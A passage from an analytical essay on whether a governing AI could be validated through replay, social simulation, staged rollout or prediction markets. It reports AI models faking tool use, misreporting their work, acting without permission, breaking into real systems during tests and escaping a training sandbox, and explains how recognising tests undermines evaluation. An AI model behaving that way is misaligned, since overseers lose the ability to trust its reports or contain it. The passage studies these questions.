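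In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the worst error for GPT-5.4. Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. But in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about, it beat that assumption 8 times. The researchers revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out but before they looked at the outcomes, so the forecasts were blind, though not strictly made in advance.

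To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The users were the same, so any remaining error had to come from flaws in the replay. Most of the largest errors did, which is encouraging because engineers can fix those flaws. Without the errors caused by the replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5×.

The method works because a reply cannot change the conversation that came before it, and because people brought much the same requests to GPT-5.4 as to GPT-5.2. In performative prediction terms, the inputs hardly depended on which model was deployed. When the researchers replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from 1.75× to 2.44×. They warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden, large change in what a model can do.

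A governing AI would be such a change. Developers could give it the files that cabinets had on the first morning of past banking crises and ask for its decisions. With thousands of such files, they might learn how often it lied to parliament or reached for emergency powers, which would be useful to know. But the file for the second morning records what happened after the cabinet's decision. If the AI had closed a bank that the cabinet rescued, the rest of the file would not show what followed from the AI's choice. Williams and colleagues simulate only one reply, and found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with more. One reply may be enough when the misbehaviour is in the reply itself, but whether closing the bank was a good decision depends on what depositors would have done next.

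Rare failures are another difficulty. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a governing AI makes 1,000 major decisions a year, and each has an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39 percent. Even the lowest failure rate the method can detect would therefore be far too high for a government.

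OpenAI has also tried the method on AI agents that write software. These agents constantly use tools, so a second AI model has to simulate what each tool would have returned during the replay. Researchers gave that model the original session, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model, trying to tell simulated sessions from real ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without those aids the figure was 11.6 percent. A governing AI's tools would include ministries, courts and markets, and a model simulating them would have to predict how they respond to orders that nobody has ever given.

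### Simulated economies

Economists were simulating whole societies before language models could play the role of people. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a small world in which workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. A planner sets income tax rates at the start of every tax year, for ten years. Over many runs, the workers learn to get the most income for the least effort, the planner learns to raise social welfare, and each adapts to the other.

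The project first tested its planner in a much simpler economy, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax rates. The planner arrived at nearly the same rates, which helps build trust in it. In the larger world, with four workers, its taxes beat Saez's by 8 percent on one measure of welfare and by 12 percent on the product of equality and productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 percent and 8.6 percent.

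Zheng, Trott and colleagues say that their framework does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because the simulated workers change their behaviour when taxes change. This is true inside the simulation, where the workers even learned, without being programmed to, to avoid tax by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into low-tax brackets. But they could respond only with the actions the simulation gave them, which did not include emigrating, forging their accounts or voting the planner out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the ranking of the taxes depends on workers having no responses outside the modelled actions, and on which measure of welfare the planner uses.

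An earlier paper from the same project, *The AI Economist* (2020), also tested the taxes on people recruited online. In simulation, the planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 percent over the alternatives. With human participants, the trade-off was only similar to that under Saez's taxes, though the planner's taxes did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. The participants were still only playing a game, and the 2021 paper describes its results as a first step that is not ready for real-world policy.

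*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) had a language model play up to 100 workers, each with a written biography and a skill level drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. Another copy of the model played the planner, which set taxes. In one version the workers could vote to replace the planner. The planner achieved 90 percent of the best attainable welfare when it changed taxes every 128 steps, but only 62 percent when it changed them every 8, because workers had no time to adapt. This is a warning about any ruler that can change its policies faster than people can adjust to them.

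The paper compares tax schedules with one another inside the simulation, so it cannot show how real taxpayers would respond. It also assumes some of the simulated workers' reactions. In one version, a mismatch of a single tax bracket halves a worker's utility, but real people might mind much less or much more.

### Do simulated people react like real ones?

Researchers can check simulated people by having them repeat experiments already run on humans. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in a trial of 11 ways to change climate beliefs and behaviour. Three language models received each participant's profile and predicted that person's answers.

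The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as ordinary regressions, with errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. For the effects of the interventions, which a policymaker would want to know, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4.

Showing the models examples from similar respondents made individual answers more realistic, but the estimated effects got worse in 8 of 9 comparisons. In one, the error rose from 8 points to 44. Developers who chose the most realistic simulation would therefore have had a worse guide to policy. Part of the reason seems to be that action followed belief more closely in the simulation than in real life. The correlation between the two was 0.11 among the humans and at least 0.39 in the simulated answers.

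The three models were small and are no longer new. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, tested eight more recent ones on 30 classic experiments in social science. They first asked each model which way the effect went, then had it play the participants, who interacted over several rounds. The best model predicted the direction correctly for about 28 of the 30 experiments and got about 2 backwards. When it played the participants, the effect went the right way in about 20 and the wrong way in 6, and there was no effect in the other 4. (The models may have read about these experiments, which would flatter their direct predictions.)

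A model can get every individual right and still get the group wrong, as an example from the paper shows. Two people each choose 0 or 1 at random. In a second round, the first person repeats their choice, and the second person, who has seen it, chooses again. Suppose the second person copies the first if they are human and picks the opposite if they are simulated. In both cases each person chooses 1 half the time in each round, so a check on individuals would find a perfect match. But in the second round the human pair always agree and the simulated pair never do. If the second person had seen nothing and repeated their own choice, the pair would have agreed half the time. Letting the second person see the first person's choice therefore raises agreement by 50 percentage points among humans and lowers it by 50 in the simulation.

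Zheng, Yao and colleagues found that simulations did worse when more steps lay between the intervention and its result. In experiments on networks and communication, the models got the direction of an effect wrong almost as often as they got it right. Larger populations made no significant difference, and neither did giving the model its own prediction of the result. The best model's score, which is the share of effects in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 depending on how the instructions were worded. The longest chains of steps in the study involved strategic expectations or culture passing between generations, and a century of AI rule would involve both many times.

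In a simulated trial, the treatment assigned to a person can also change the background the model gives them. In a real trial, participants' backgrounds are settled before anyone assigns them to a group. A language model starts with only a short description of a person and fills in the rest after reading which treatment the person gets. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that this makes a simulated experiment more like an observational study. For example, if the prompt says that a 40-year-old woman receives a fuel subsidy, the model might simulate someone poorer than if the prompt says she receives none. The comparison would then mix the effect of the subsidy with the effect of poverty.

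Giving simulated people longer biographies does not solve the problem. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared simulated copies of real people with the people themselves. Copies built from rich personal data had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for copies built from demographic facts alone and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation between a copy's answers and the person's was about 0.2.

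Better models may well narrow these gaps, and some researchers now run the right kind of check. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares the simulated effect of an intervention with the result of a field experiment on humans. But the field is growing faster than its standards. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) found about 4,200 search results on the subject for the first three months of 2026. Every check of this kind also needs results from an experiment already run on people. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) points out that agents trained to imitate people may generalise poorly to conditions unlike their training data, which are the conditions policymakers most want to simulate.

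### When the simulation has to contain the AI

A simulation of AI rule has to include the AI, the people it governs and what those people believe about it. A capable AI would forecast people's reactions before acting, so the simulated AI would need its own model of the simulated world. The people in that model would be reacting to an AI that forecasts their reactions, so the model would have to contain another AI with its own model, and so on without end. Real people would also hear that the AI had passed, and might trust it more or resist it harder as a result, so the simulation would have to include the effects of publishing its results.

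A simulation may still give a usable answer despite this regress. The election forecast in the earlier example settled because each correction was half the size of the one before. If reactions to reactions shrink in the same way, programmers can stop after a few levels and lose little accuracy. If they grow, the answer will depend on where the programmers stop.

To tell which case applies, the developers need to know how strongly people would react to being governed by an AI. They could build a second simulation to find out, but then they would have to validate that one. However many simulations they build, the last one must rest on an untested assumption.

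Another problem arises if the governing AI, or a closely related model, also simulates the people it governs. Developers might do this because it could be the best model they have. Suppose the AI wrongly predicts that people will accept losing their local councils. The simulated people would then accept it, because their responses come from the same model, and the AI would pass the test despite its mistake.

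Some researchers hope to replace testing with proof. In an approach called "guaranteed safe AI", they propose to write down a mathematical model of the world and a definition of unacceptable harm, then prove that the AI's actions keep the probability of harm below a small number δ. The proof would apply only to the model. If the model's probability for any set of histories could be wrong by as much as d, the bound on the probability of harm in the real world would be δ + d. With δ at one in a million and d at 5 percent, that bound is about 5 percent, and nearly all of it comes from d, which nobody has proved. The developers could instead prove the result for a whole family of models that includes worlds like both A and B. This guarantee would be much stronger, but an AI that has to be safe in every such world might not be allowed to do much. The developers would also still have to justify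 leaving any other world out of the family.

### Safe tests and real authority

A test before deployment must prevent the AI's decisions from doing serious damage, which they could do once the AI had real authority. Even a very realistic test therefore differs from deployment in the most important respect. Williams and colleagues face a small version of this problem with software agents, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms that the test is meant to predict.

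Differences between a simulation and the world affect the result if the AI can recognise them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which evaluators think there is an even chance that an AI has bad aims, in which case it would misbehave in 1 percent of tasks. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that it has bad aims falls below 1 in 20,000. But if the AI can always recognise a test, and behaves well only in tests, the same 1,000 results leave the chance at 50 percent. If it recognises 95 percent of the tests, only the other 50 count as evidence, and the chance is still about 38 percent.

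Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and it is already common. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified about 99 to 100 percent of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked, and a model that can recognise a test may not act on it. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's failure to mention a test is no evidence that it is unaware of one.

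Developers can nearly remove the difference between testing and deployment for chatbots by replaying real conversations, but they have no records of an AI governing the world to replay. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that a high-stakes task may itself look like a test, since developers have probably not yet given models such work outside of tests.

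Tests can also affect the world outside them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security evaluations. Connecting a test to more of the world to make it more realistic also makes such accidents more likely.

### What simulation is good for

Simulation is much better at showing that a policy is bad than that it is good. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes a similar point about tests of an AI's abilities, which can prove that a system has a skill but not that it lacks one. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws in one test and 71 percent when other researchers gave it better tools.

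The policy that ended in disaster one time in ten, for instance, would be easy to catch if the simulation could produce the disaster. The chance of missing it in 50 independent runs is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. Developers would still have to check that the simulation itself had not caused the failure. If the AI promised towns more water than the reservoirs held, they could reject the policy without knowing how people react to AI rule. A simulated revolution would be weaker evidence because it would depend on the simulation's model of those reactions, which nobody has validated.

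Comparing candidates is harder, but some errors cancel. If a simulation overestimates rainfall and adds 20 points to every policy's score, the ranking doesn't change. The errors cancel only if the candidates provoke similar reactions. Two AIs that schedule reservoir repairs differently probably would, but an AI that consults local councils and one that abolishes them would not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends using simulated societies to generate hypotheses and run pre-tests, not to replace field experiments.

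Simulation can also show which assumptions a decision depends on. In the tax game built by Zheng, Trott and colleagues, a standard regression on the simulated incomes put elasticity, the strength with which incomes respond to tax rates, at about 0.87, but Saez's formula produced the best results with elasticity set to about 3. The regression treated the workers as independent, but when high taxes led the richest builder to buy less wood and stone, the poorer gatherers lost income too. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for systematic checks of this kind, because small changes in a simulated society can lead to very different outcomes.

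To apply this check to a governing AI, let s be the share of essential skills that people lose in the first decade of AI rule. Suppose that, in simulation, a bold policy scores 80 − 250s and a cautious one scores 60 − 50s. The bold policy scores higher if s is below 10 percent, and the cautious one does if s is above it. At 5 percent the scores are 67.5 and 57.5, and at 20 percent they are 30 and 50. The developers still don't know s, but they now know that the choice between the policies could depend on it and how precisely they need to measure it. To measure it, they would have to observe real people living with such a system.

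## Could authority be handed over in stages?

Developers could first let people live with such a system on a small scale. A *staged rollout* expands a system's scope in stages, with a check before each one. A governing AI might go through five stages. In the first, it advises a water agency, and officials decide what to do. In the second, it runs the agency, setting prices and opening reservoirs without asking anyone. In the third, it governs a city, and in the fourth, a country, with an army, a currency and the power to make laws. In the fifth, it governs the world.

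The ladder would produce evidence that no archive or simulation can. Worlds A and B differ in how people respond to AI rule, and by the third rung a whole city would be responding to it. If residents began to lose skills the city depended on, evaluators might notice and stop the handover.

Four conditions determine how strongly success at one stage supports moving to the next. The next stage has to resemble the last in the ways that matter. The effects of each stage have to show before people decide on the next. Each stage has to change the world little enough that a surprise does limited damage. And people have to be able to go back. Trials of a new drug often come close to meeting all four, since the next thousand patients resemble the last thousand, many side effects appear within months, doctors can raise the dose gradually, and patients can usually stop taking the drug. Handing authority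 to a governing AI would meet these conditions less well with each new stage.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the AI governs 100 cities for ten years without a serious failure, which makes 1,000 clean city-years. Let p be the chance of a failure in any one city-year. If the city-years are independent, the chance of n clean ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who wants 95 percent confidence can rule out every p that would make such a record less than 5 percent likely. The highest p that remains satisfies

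(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With n = 1,000, the failure rate is at most about 0.3 percent a year.

This calculation needs no theory of how societies work, which is an advantage over a simulation. But a risk of 0.3 percent a year is high for a government, because over a century it adds up to a 26 percent chance of at least one failure. To show that the risk over a century is below 1 percent, the evaluator would need about 30,000 city-years without a failure, or 100 cities for 300 years.

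The bound also applies only to trials like the ones that produced it. All 100 cities would run on the same AI, so some faults would strike them together. If the AI misreads one city's flood maps, that is a local fault, and it had 1,000 chances to appear. But suppose the AI would respond to a worldwide banking crisis by freezing everyone's savings. That fault had only ten chances, one for each year, because a crisis would reach every city at once. Ten clean years allow a failure rate of up to 26 percent a year. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30 percent, because it is less accurate when n is small.)

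Other failures, such as starting a world war or closing the last university course in a subject, cannot happen in a city at all, so even a long clean record from cities puts no upper limit on their probability. A city can also get help from outside. If its hospitals fail, other cities can take the patients, and if its harvest fails, it can buy food. Part of its good record may therefore be due to governments that the AI does not control.

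Until the last stage of the handover, no AI has governed the world, so n, the number of world-years of AI rule, is zero and the formula rules out nothing.

### Results that shrink at scale

Economists have estimated how far a small-scale result can mislead. *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) simulated a $500 increase in the college tuition subsidy, funded by a proportional tax, in a model economy designed to resemble the United States in the mid-1980s. When wages were held fixed, as in a small trial, college attendance rose by 5.3 percent. When wages could adjust, it rose by 0.46 percent, less than a tenth as much.

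Wages explain the difference. If a few hundred extra people go to college, graduate pay doesn't change. If more people go to college across the whole country, graduates become less scarce and their pay falls relative to everyone else's. Young people in the model foresee this, so fewer of them enrol. A trial in one town would find something close to the larger effect, and that result would be accurate for the town.

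Scale also changed who the policy affected. Under a much larger $5,000 subsidy, about 0.3 percent of people did not go to college but would have gone without the policy. People who never went to college paid higher taxes, but their wages rose because their skills became scarcer. A small trial would have treated these people as an unaffected comparison group.

These figures come from a model, but Heckman and colleagues report that the gap remained large when they changed other assumptions, including the tax schedule. They also found that if students did not foresee the fall in graduate pay, enrolment in the first years of the national policy was much closer to the small-scale result. Even a full-scale rollout could therefore seem to confirm the pilot at first.

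Results from a city under AI rule could be misleading in the same way. Suppose the city gains 10,000 jobs, but 8,000 of them moved from other cities because firms liked its efficient permit process. The city's figures would be accurate, but a world under the same policy could not draw jobs from elsewhere, so it would gain at most the equivalent of 2,000.

Kenya's government planned to hire teachers on fixed-term contracts outside the civil service. In a trial reported in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher. Each school in the second group got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision Kenya, and each school in the third got one through the government, under identical contracts.

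In the charity's schools, test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. In the government's schools, the effect was significantly smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Differences between the teachers explained little of this gap.

Bold and colleagues point instead to politics and administration. The government's teachers waited longer for their pay, and their schools had fewer monitoring visits. The teachers' union was also campaigning against the national programme and demanding permanent jobs for everyone the government hired. Teachers who expected the union to win had less reason to believe that their jobs depended on their performance. The evidence for this explanation is more tentative than the evidence for the gap itself. But the union was reacting to the next stage, and its reaction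 seems to have changed the result of the current one. The same could happen in any staged handover of authority. People would probably react differently to a city pilot if they knew it was a step towards AI rule of the world.

The trial also shows that political pressure can override a gate between stages. It ran from June 2010 to October 2011, but the ministry, under such pressure, hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide in October 2010, a year before the results were in. The national programme left out the contract features that had produced the largest gains.

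Pilots can still be useful. Bold and colleagues mention deworming campaigns as a small programme that governments successfully expanded. Their own pilot revealed the problem in Kenya because they had one group of schools work with the institution that would run the national programme. Developers of a governing AI could likewise test the system among real ministries, unions and courts instead of specially chosen partners. They could do so up to the level of a country, but there is no world government to partner with for the last step.

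### Effects that arrive late

A check before each step is useful only if the effects of the last step have appeared. In the theory of performative reinforcement learning described earlier, the environment adjusts completely as soon as a new policy is in force. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the environment adjust gradually, so that each round's environment depends on both the policy and the previous environment.

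In their experiments, one program proposes how to steer a figure around a grid, and a second program can override it. The second program does not switch at once to its new way of responding. Each round, its behaviour is a mixture of w parts new response and 1 − w parts old behaviour. If the first program keeps the same policy for t rounds, the second has moved

1 − (1 − w)ᵗ

of the way to its final behaviour. Suppose a society adjusts to AI rule like this, with w = 0.1 a year. In the first year it moves 10 percent of the way. In the second it moves a tenth of the remaining 90 percent, which is another 9. A two-year pilot would therefore show 19 percent of the final effect.

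An evaluator who knew w could correct for this by dividing the two-year result by 0.19. In principle, the evaluator could calculate w from the pilot itself, because each year's change is 1 − w times the previous year's. If incomes rise by 1.0 percentage points in the first year and a further 0.9 in the second, w is 0.1 and the final gain is 10 points. But if each figure could be wrong by even 0.1 points, the data are consistent with any final gain of about 4 points or more.

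The pilot can also make a harmful policy look beneficial if the benefits arrive sooner than the harms. Suppose AI rule brings an immediate gain of 10 points by reducing waste and corruption, but also a harm that gradually grows to 30 points as people lose the habit of running their own affairs. If each year brings 10 percent of the remaining harm, the net effect after two years is a gain of 4.3 points. It becomes a loss during the fourth year and eventually approaches a loss of 20 points.

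Waiting longer at each stage would let more of a policy's effects appear, but it would take too long. Rank and colleagues study a version of this approach in which the learner keeps each policy for several rounds before changing it. Their best method also combines data from all of those rounds, with more weight on the recent ones. It settled fastest in their experiments, but each run lasted about 12,000 deployments, and a governing AI would have far fewer. With w at 0.1, 95 percent of an effect takes about 29 years to appear, so waiting that long on each of the four lower rungs would take 116 years. By then the AI with the clean record would be out of date, and its successor would not have that record.

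The theory also assumes that the environment's sensitivity to its own previous state is less than one, so the influence of the past fades. Under a fixed policy, the environment then settles into a state that depends on the policy but not on where it started. If societies worked like that, people could undo any mistake by restoring the old policy and waiting.

### Thresholds and lock-in

Smaller steps might make mistakes easier to undo. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, replaces the rungs with a sliding scale. An organisation gives the AI's recommendation a weight α between 0 and 1, and gives the rest of the weight to a reference process that it has validated independently:

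decision = α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation).

If the AI proposes releasing 80 units of water from a reservoir, the agency's existing rule says 50, and α, the weight given to the AI's proposal, is 0.2, the agency releases 56. The agency raises α as evidence of the AI's reliability builds up and lowers it when the evidence gets worse, giving little weight to the AI's own statements of confidence.

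Dixon tested this on artificial data and on replayed market history. A simpler rule that pulled decisions back towards the reference did best when the AI was consistently poor, but the adaptive method did best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. This result is encouraging for decisions about quantities such as water or money. The method is harder to apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to go to war, because they have no intermediate option. It also works only if the reference process is maintained. After running for twenty years with α at 1, an agency may no longer have anyone who can work out what the old rule would recommend.

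A gradual handover also does not protect against a *threshold*, a point at which a small further step has a large effect. Suppose a country has 100 cities, each employing 50 water engineers, and universities teach water engineering only while there are at least 2,000 jobs in it. The AI takes over one city's water system at a time, and that city's engineers leave. After 60 handovers, exactly 2,000 jobs remain, the courses are still open and every city has clean water. By the 3/n rule, the chance that the next handover causes a failure is at most 5 percent. In fact, the 61st handover is certain to close the courses.

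The rule fails because each of the 60 handovers brought the country closer to the threshold, so they were not repeated trials of the same thing. None of the results showed this change. Evaluators could have avoided this failure by counting engineers, but only if they had known that the number of engineers mattered.

Once the courses have closed, giving one city back to human engineers will not reopen them, because the lecturers have left and students have chosen other careers. This is *lock-in*, where reversing the step that caused a change no longer reverses the change. It breaks the assumption that the effects of the past fade, since the same policy now leads to different results depending on what came before.

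Delay and lock-in together produce what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change has become slow and expensive.

Suppose that 10 percent of an AI's remaining effect on a city appears each year, as before, and that 15 percent of the remaining officials who could take over from it retire or lose their skills each year:

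| Years of AI rule | Share of final effect that has appeared | Share of officials who could still take over |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 72% |
| 5 | 41% | 44% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 4% |

If the city needs at least half of those officials to govern itself again, it must decide within a little over four years, by which time only 36 percent of the effect will have appeared.

The city might slow the loss shown in the right-hand column to 3 percent a year by paying officials to stay in practice, perhaps by having them run one district themselves. It could then wait almost 23 years, by which time about 91 percent of the effect would have appeared. Keeping officials in practice is expensive, though, and after ten good years a council looking for savings would be tempted to stop paying for it.

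### What OpenAI's gates caught in 2026

AI companies already release their models in stages, and OpenAI's recent releases show that checks during this process can find dangerous capabilities. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the company's own rules. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

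OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then gave the advanced security capabilities to a small group of testers that, according to Fortune (2026), included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it would widen access once it was confident that the model could help defenders without too much risk of misuse. On 3 September it released a more restricted version to a limited set of organisations, and in *GPT-6 Astra* it promised that version to paying users and software developers over the following days.

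One of the checks was a trap based on the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. Testers gave a model extremely hard tasks and left forbidden targets within its reach. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56 percent of tests (the launch page gives 48 percent for what seems to be the same test). Astra never did, but that result still allows some risk. If there had been 300 independent tests, for example, its true rate could be as high as 1 percent under the same conditions.

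The two models ranked in the opposite order on a different test. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. So whether Astra looked like an improvement depended on which situation the testers had thought to create.

The next gate stopped a model completely. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in its tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This is good evidence that a gate can work even when a company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead.

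In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, while competing hard with Anthropic and raising money, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The successor had passed the gate, but Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its safety document that the new model more often leaves out obstacles it met when it reports on its work. The model also shows more signs of recognising tests, which makes the next gate less reliable. OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions. They may well be less serious than the faults in GPT-6.1, but someone had to decide how much incomplete reporting was acceptable, and a company under pressure could set that level too high.

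The system under test was also changing quickly. Infobae reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's September release. A clean record for GPT-6 Astra is therefore weaker evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra.

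These gates caught only faults in a model's own actions, which testers could find without waiting for society to react. OpenAI could also stop the model without its consent when it found a fault. On 20 September, an agent in training that should have been working offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The delay did little damage in this case.

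### Why the last step is different

On each rung below the top, someone outside the AI's authority could take that authority back:

| Rung | Who could reverse the step | What they could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The officials who receive it | Their own judgement |
| One agency | The city council | Its budget and other agencies' staff |
| One city | The national government | National police, courts and money |
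| One country | Its citizens, perhaps with foreign help | Countries that the AI does not govern |
| The world | Only people under the AI's rule | Whatever independent power they have kept |

Extending an AI's authority from one city to two would be a larger version of the same arrangement, but extending it from one country to the world would leave no one who could act from outside, no place without an AI ruler to compare results with, and no refuge for people who wanted to leave.

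The AI's designers could try to replace the outsiders with a rule, such as one giving an elected assembly the power to dismiss the AI, along with its own guards and control of the electricity supply. If that power were dependable, the last stage would be much more like the earlier ones. But evaluators could test it only in the earlier stages, where the AI would know that a national government or other countries backed the assembly. A successful dismissal in one city would be weak evidence that an assembly could dismiss an AI that controlled every police force and had decades to prepare.

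A made-up example shows how much evaluators could still learn from the lower rungs. Suppose they start by giving the AI a 50 percent chance of governing well, a 25 percent chance of having an ordinary fault, and a 25 percent chance of having a fault that can appear only when it governs the world. Each of the four lower rungs would reveal an ordinary fault half the time. If no fault appears on any of them, the chance of an ordinary fault falls from 25 percent to about 2 percent, and the chance that the AI would govern well rises from 50 percent to about 65 percent.

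But the chance of the world-scale fault has also risen, from 25 percent to 33 percent. Passing all four stages rules out some of the alternatives, but an AI with the world-scale fault would have passed them too. More trials at the same stages would therefore not lower the figure. The evaluators have more reason to trust the AI overall, but they have not tested for the largest remaining danger.

### Limits that never lift

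A defender of staged rollout can reply that people do not have to take the last step. They could limit the AI's scope so that it never governs more than half of the world's regions, or never controls armies, elections or its own replacement. They could also limit its term by returning each region to human government every ten years.

Under such limits, past trials would resemble future ones. Suppose there are 60 regions, and the AI governs 30 of them at any time for ten-year terms. A century would produce 300 terms. If none failed, the rate of local failures would be at most 1 percent per term, and this bound would also apply to the next term. The regions under human government would provide a rough comparison and keep trained officials who could take over elsewhere.

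Some of the earlier problems would remain. A fault that affected all 30 regions at once would have had only ten chances to appear in the century, so the bound for such faults would be 26 percent per decade. At the rate in the earlier example, slow effects would be only 65 percent complete when a ten-year term ended. Longer terms would reveal more, but would give people more time to forget how to govern.

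The main drawback is that the AI would never become a governing AI in the full sense. People would learn from all those terms how well the limited arrangement works, but they still wouldn't know the value of full authority. They would also have to give up whatever only a single world authority could provide, such as an end to wars between states. Someone who wanted the AI for that purpose would see the limits as a failure, but someone who mainly wanted better schools and cleaner water might lose very little.

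The limits would also have to hold in practice. An AI that governed half the world's regions might gain control of the others through loans, trade or advice, without breaking the limit on its formal authority. After several successful decades, people might also vote to let it govern a 31st region, then a 32nd. Each extension would look as safe as the last, just as each handover did to the country that was losing its engineers. To prevent this, people would have to decide at the start how many regions must stay under human government, and keep to that number even when the AI's record gave them no obvious reason to.

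## Could prediction markets judge the policy in advance?

People have to decide on the next step, whether it is a 31st region or the whole world, before they know how it will turn out. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed making decisions like this by betting on the results.

His idea builds on the *prediction market*, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a city's reservoir runs dry this summer, and it trades at 30 cents. An engineer who thinks the chance is 40 percent expects to gain 10 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 20 percent sells. The price is a rough estimate of the event's probability, and anyone with information not yet reflected in the price can make money by trading on it.

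Hanson suggested in 1999 that organisations could use such markets to choose between options. He calls the version for governments *futarchy*, and its slogan is "vote on values, bet on beliefs". *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* explains that people would still decide democratically what they want and how to measure it, and betting markets would pick the policies.

Suppose voters have agreed on a welfare index from 0 to 100, despite disagreements about whose preferences should count. Organisers open two conditional markets. In both, a contract pays $1 for every point on the index at some later date. Bets in one market count only if people deploy the AI, and bets in the other only if they don't. After the decision, the organisers refund every bet in the market that no longer applies. If the "with AI" contract trades at $68 and the "without AI" contract at $60, futarchy's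 rule is to deploy the AI.

Organisers can also build conditional bets out of ordinary contracts. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* gives the example of a decision about moving troops. If "$1 if troops move and there is a war" sells for 12 cents, and "$1 if troops move" sells for 40 cents, the implied chance of war if troops move is 12/40, or 30 percent.

Prediction markets appeal to evaluators because traders can use any evidence, including old records, simulations, pilot programs and gossip from inside the AI company, and lose money if they weigh it badly.

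### Conditional prices and causal effects

Suppose the AI is equally likely to be good or bad, and that deploying it would bring welfare of 80 if it is good and 20 if it is bad. Deploying it today would yield 50 on average, while carrying on without it would yield 60, so people should not deploy it today. But they plan to wait for an auditors' report before deciding, and traders expect them to deploy the AI 80 percent of the time if it is good and 20 percent of the time if it is bad.

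A trader who bids before the report knows that her bet will count only if people deploy the AI. Good AIs will make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent of all cases and bad AIs that people deploy anyway will make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent. So if people do deploy it, the chance that it is good is 80 percent, and the contract is worth

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68.

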